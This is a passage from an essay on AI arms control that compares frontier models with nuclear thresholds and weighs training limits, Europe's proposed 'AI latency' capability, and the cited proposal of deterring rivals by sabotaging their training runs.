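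The argument is mostly right about promises. Fuhrmann explains that a signal is convincing when a state with worse intentions wouldn't send it, as with a defence treaty backed by troops on an ally's soil. A government can easily promise to keep a model out of offensive cyber operations, and it could break that promise within days without moving anything an outsider could see. The promise is somewhat more credible from a country where companies can sue the government and employees talk to newspapers. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic became public this way, but a rival would be unwise to count on that happening again.

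Even if an AI threshold were possible, it would give a state less bargaining power than a nuclear one. Japan can let China understand that a serious attack might lead to a Japanese bomb, and the threat has force because China would rather Japan didn't have one. A state can't use its frontier model in the same way if rivals assume that its army is already using it, because they have already allowed for the military use it would be threatening.

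### An earlier line, a later line, or none

If there is no good stopping point at the model, states could look for one before or after it, or they could accept each other as armed.

| Where states stop | What rivals could observe | Time needed to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training above a set scale | New data centres and long training runs, with more doubt as algorithms improve | Months, and longer if the state must build a data centre |
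| Before connecting models to weapons or command systems | Some equipment and field trials, but almost nothing inside a headquarters | Days or weeks where the model and network are ready, months for new equipment |
| Nowhere: the leading states count as armed | Nothing in particular | Not applicable |

A limit on training does best on both tests, and it may not need a treaty at first. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement or admitting inspectors. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which Schelling wrote in 1960 during the pause, attributes it to the expectation that each side would abstain only as long as the other did. He thought both sides had probably kept to the pause, except perhaps for tests that were easy to disguise.

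The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within about two weeks. One advantage of a similar understanding on AI would be that a large training run takes months, so the other side might notice it before it finished. But a training run is less obviously a violation than a nuclear explosion, which is a single event that no company sets off for commercial reasons. The two governments would first have to agree how large a run is too large.

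A limit on training would also leave existing models in military use. The parties would be threshold states only with respect to more dangerous models that nobody had yet built. The leading state would give up more than the others, because those behind could keep training until they reached the limit. So a government that believed its lead was worth a great deal would be the hardest to persuade to accept it.

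The later line would be closer to the uses people fear. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check what software the other's commanders consult, but the commitment may hold anyway because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war for him. Leaders have less reason to hold back from lesser uses. A commander who thinks a model will help him find enemy artillery faster has good reason to connect it, and could do so quickly in an emergency if his staff had prepared the connection. A state can keep up this kind of restraint where it serves its own interests, but that does little to reassure a rival who can't see it.

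Treating all the leading states as armed avoids the problem of verification and removes one cause of Schelling's race. If no state is pretending to be disarmed, a crisis doesn't begin with a rush to rearm. Governments could then work to ensure that no state would gain from a sudden attack. Schelling took this approach to arms control in 1960, arguing for weapons that would survive an attack and give their owner no reason to strike first, even if that meant having more of them.

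Deterrence of this sort works best against large, obvious attacks. It works less well against cyber operations, which their perpetrators can often deny, and it offers little reassurance to a small state without a powerful ally. It also doesn't stop competition, because states would still have reason to race for better models even if they no longer raced to turn them into weapons.

### Europe's "AI latency"

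Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) borrow the idea of a threshold in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They argue that Europe can't afford to compete with the United States and China in frontier AI, but shouldn't depend on them entirely. They cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. So they want a group of willing countries to be able to build or adapt a "good enough" model in a crisis. They call this ability AI latency, and give Japan as the clearest example of nuclear latency.

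The plan has five parts. A permanent laboratory would practise distilling, fine-tuning and adapting the best open-weight models, as Singapore already does in its state-backed SEA-LION programme. The countries would invest in shared computing power and valuable data, and train people who understand every stage of making a model. Their governments would buy some open-source software and practise switching between suppliers. Finally, they would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to a foreign model that important industries rely on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want this agreement to work like NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, so that the countries aren't arguing about the definition when they need to act.

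The trigger is plausible. A month after the article appeared, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped because of an American export-control directive.

But under this plan Europe would be missing an earlier step than Japan is. Japan has no weapon, but it already has the plutonium, which took years to accumulate. Europe would have the engineers, chips and data, but its remaining work would mostly be producing the model, which is closer to enrichment than to weaponization. Once the model was finished, European armies could use it as quickly as their networks and approvals allowed.

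Europe would also not be demonstrating restraint, because it would stop short of a frontier model on grounds of cost. No foreign government would treat a European model in peacetime as a broken promise. Ward-Jackson and McBride say their plan would provide deterrence as well as resilience. It could presumably deter attempts to pressure Europe by cutting off its AI supply, since the pressure would achieve less if Europe had a substitute. In that respect the plan is closer to keeping a strategic oil reserve than to threatening to build a bomb.

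Stopping just short of military AI makes sense as a way to keep a capability in reserve, provided Europe does most of the work beforehand. Training a new general-purpose model could take months, and a short crisis would be over by then. Adapting an open-weight model that is already on European computers would be much faster. Governments would still have to move their systems to it, and the Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Claude. Practice in changing suppliers may therefore be more useful in an emergency than the ability to train a model from scratch.

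### Threatening a rival's training runs

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the opposite fear, that a rival will go too far rather than be cut off. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose that states should deter each other from seeking AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading powers are already in roughly this position.

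The name obscures a difference in timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards the owner can copy the weights to more places than anybody can bomb. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have faced a similar deadline. Fuhrmann notes that they tend to come before a plant is in operation, partly because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq would still have had to make a bomb.

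With a nuclear programme, a government that misses the chance to stop production can still try to disrupt weaponization. If AI has no weaponization step, there is no such later opportunity, and a threat of sabotage has to apply to training. If better algorithms or more inference compute let a state reach the dangerous level without a conspicuous training run, the threat may have to apply even earlier, to the chips and data centres. The earlier the threat applies, the weaker the evidence that the target is dangerous. A half-built data centre might be meant for a dangerous model or for shops and film studios, and a government that waits to find out may wait too long. Applying the threat earlier therefore makes an attack on a harmless project more likely.

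It also weakens the promise in every threat that those who comply won't be harmed. Fuhrmann quotes Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side believes it will be safe when it stops. A country whose companies train large models all year can't easily show that it has stopped. If it expects sabotage anyway, it has reason to hide its projects and finish them sooner.

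Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues examines such attacks from the defender's side. A rival knows how far it can safely go if a red line is exact, but has to guess if it is vague. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader's suffered too. A state that expects its sabotage to remain secret also has little reason to fear punishment. Mueller says a country could leave its own data centres vulnerable to reassure others, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest, but doubts that the United States could easily do so because its industry is so large and mostly privately owned.

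### Reasons to expect less danger

Mueller doesn't conclude that the AI race will probably lead to war, because he says AI would have to give leaders a new motive to attack and deterrence would also have to fail. People who worry about AI tend to focus on the motive, but states have always had plenty of reasons to fear and dislike each other, and wars between them are still rare. Leaders generally avoid risks they recognise as large, such as openly attacking another great power.

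China might not want to stop an American project. It could let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to use faster. In that case, Chinese agents would do better to steal the research than to sabotage it. The short lag between closed and open models makes this strategy realistic, although it would appeal less to a government that believed the first to finish would win everything.

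Mueller recognises that a preventive attack requires only that a leader expect a decisive weapon, whether or not one is coming. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military promise of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do a broad range of important work better than people. He concedes that the American government has little influence over how people see AGI compared with companies that want investors to believe in its promise.

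James Fearon, in another chapter, argues that the decisive weapon is unlikely to exist because the leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons. To overcome those, a state would need to destroy them all in a first strike or block every one that an enemy launched. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, using thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or choose its movements by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence could predict without more information. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a harbour.

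A lead in AI would then be worth less than many people assume. North Korea's economy is tiny next to those of its enemies, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects the same to apply to a nuclear power that falls behind in AI. Factories would also have to build any new weapons, and militaries would have to adopt them, which gives opponents time to respond. If he is right, a rival that doubts a state's restraint on AI has reason to be annoyed and to strengthen its own forces, but not to start a war.

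He partly acknowledges the limits of his argument. AI might weaken confidence in current nuclear forces, and efforts to restore that confidence could be dangerous. Better targeting could help an attacker seize territory that isn't worth a nuclear war, and he says this might matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent.

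Above all, only states with nuclear weapons and, less certainly, their allies have the protection he describes. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran in 2025 and again in 2026 without risking nuclear retaliation. A country with an ambitious AI project but no nuclear weapons or dependable ally would be in much the same position if a stronger power decided its data centres were a threat.
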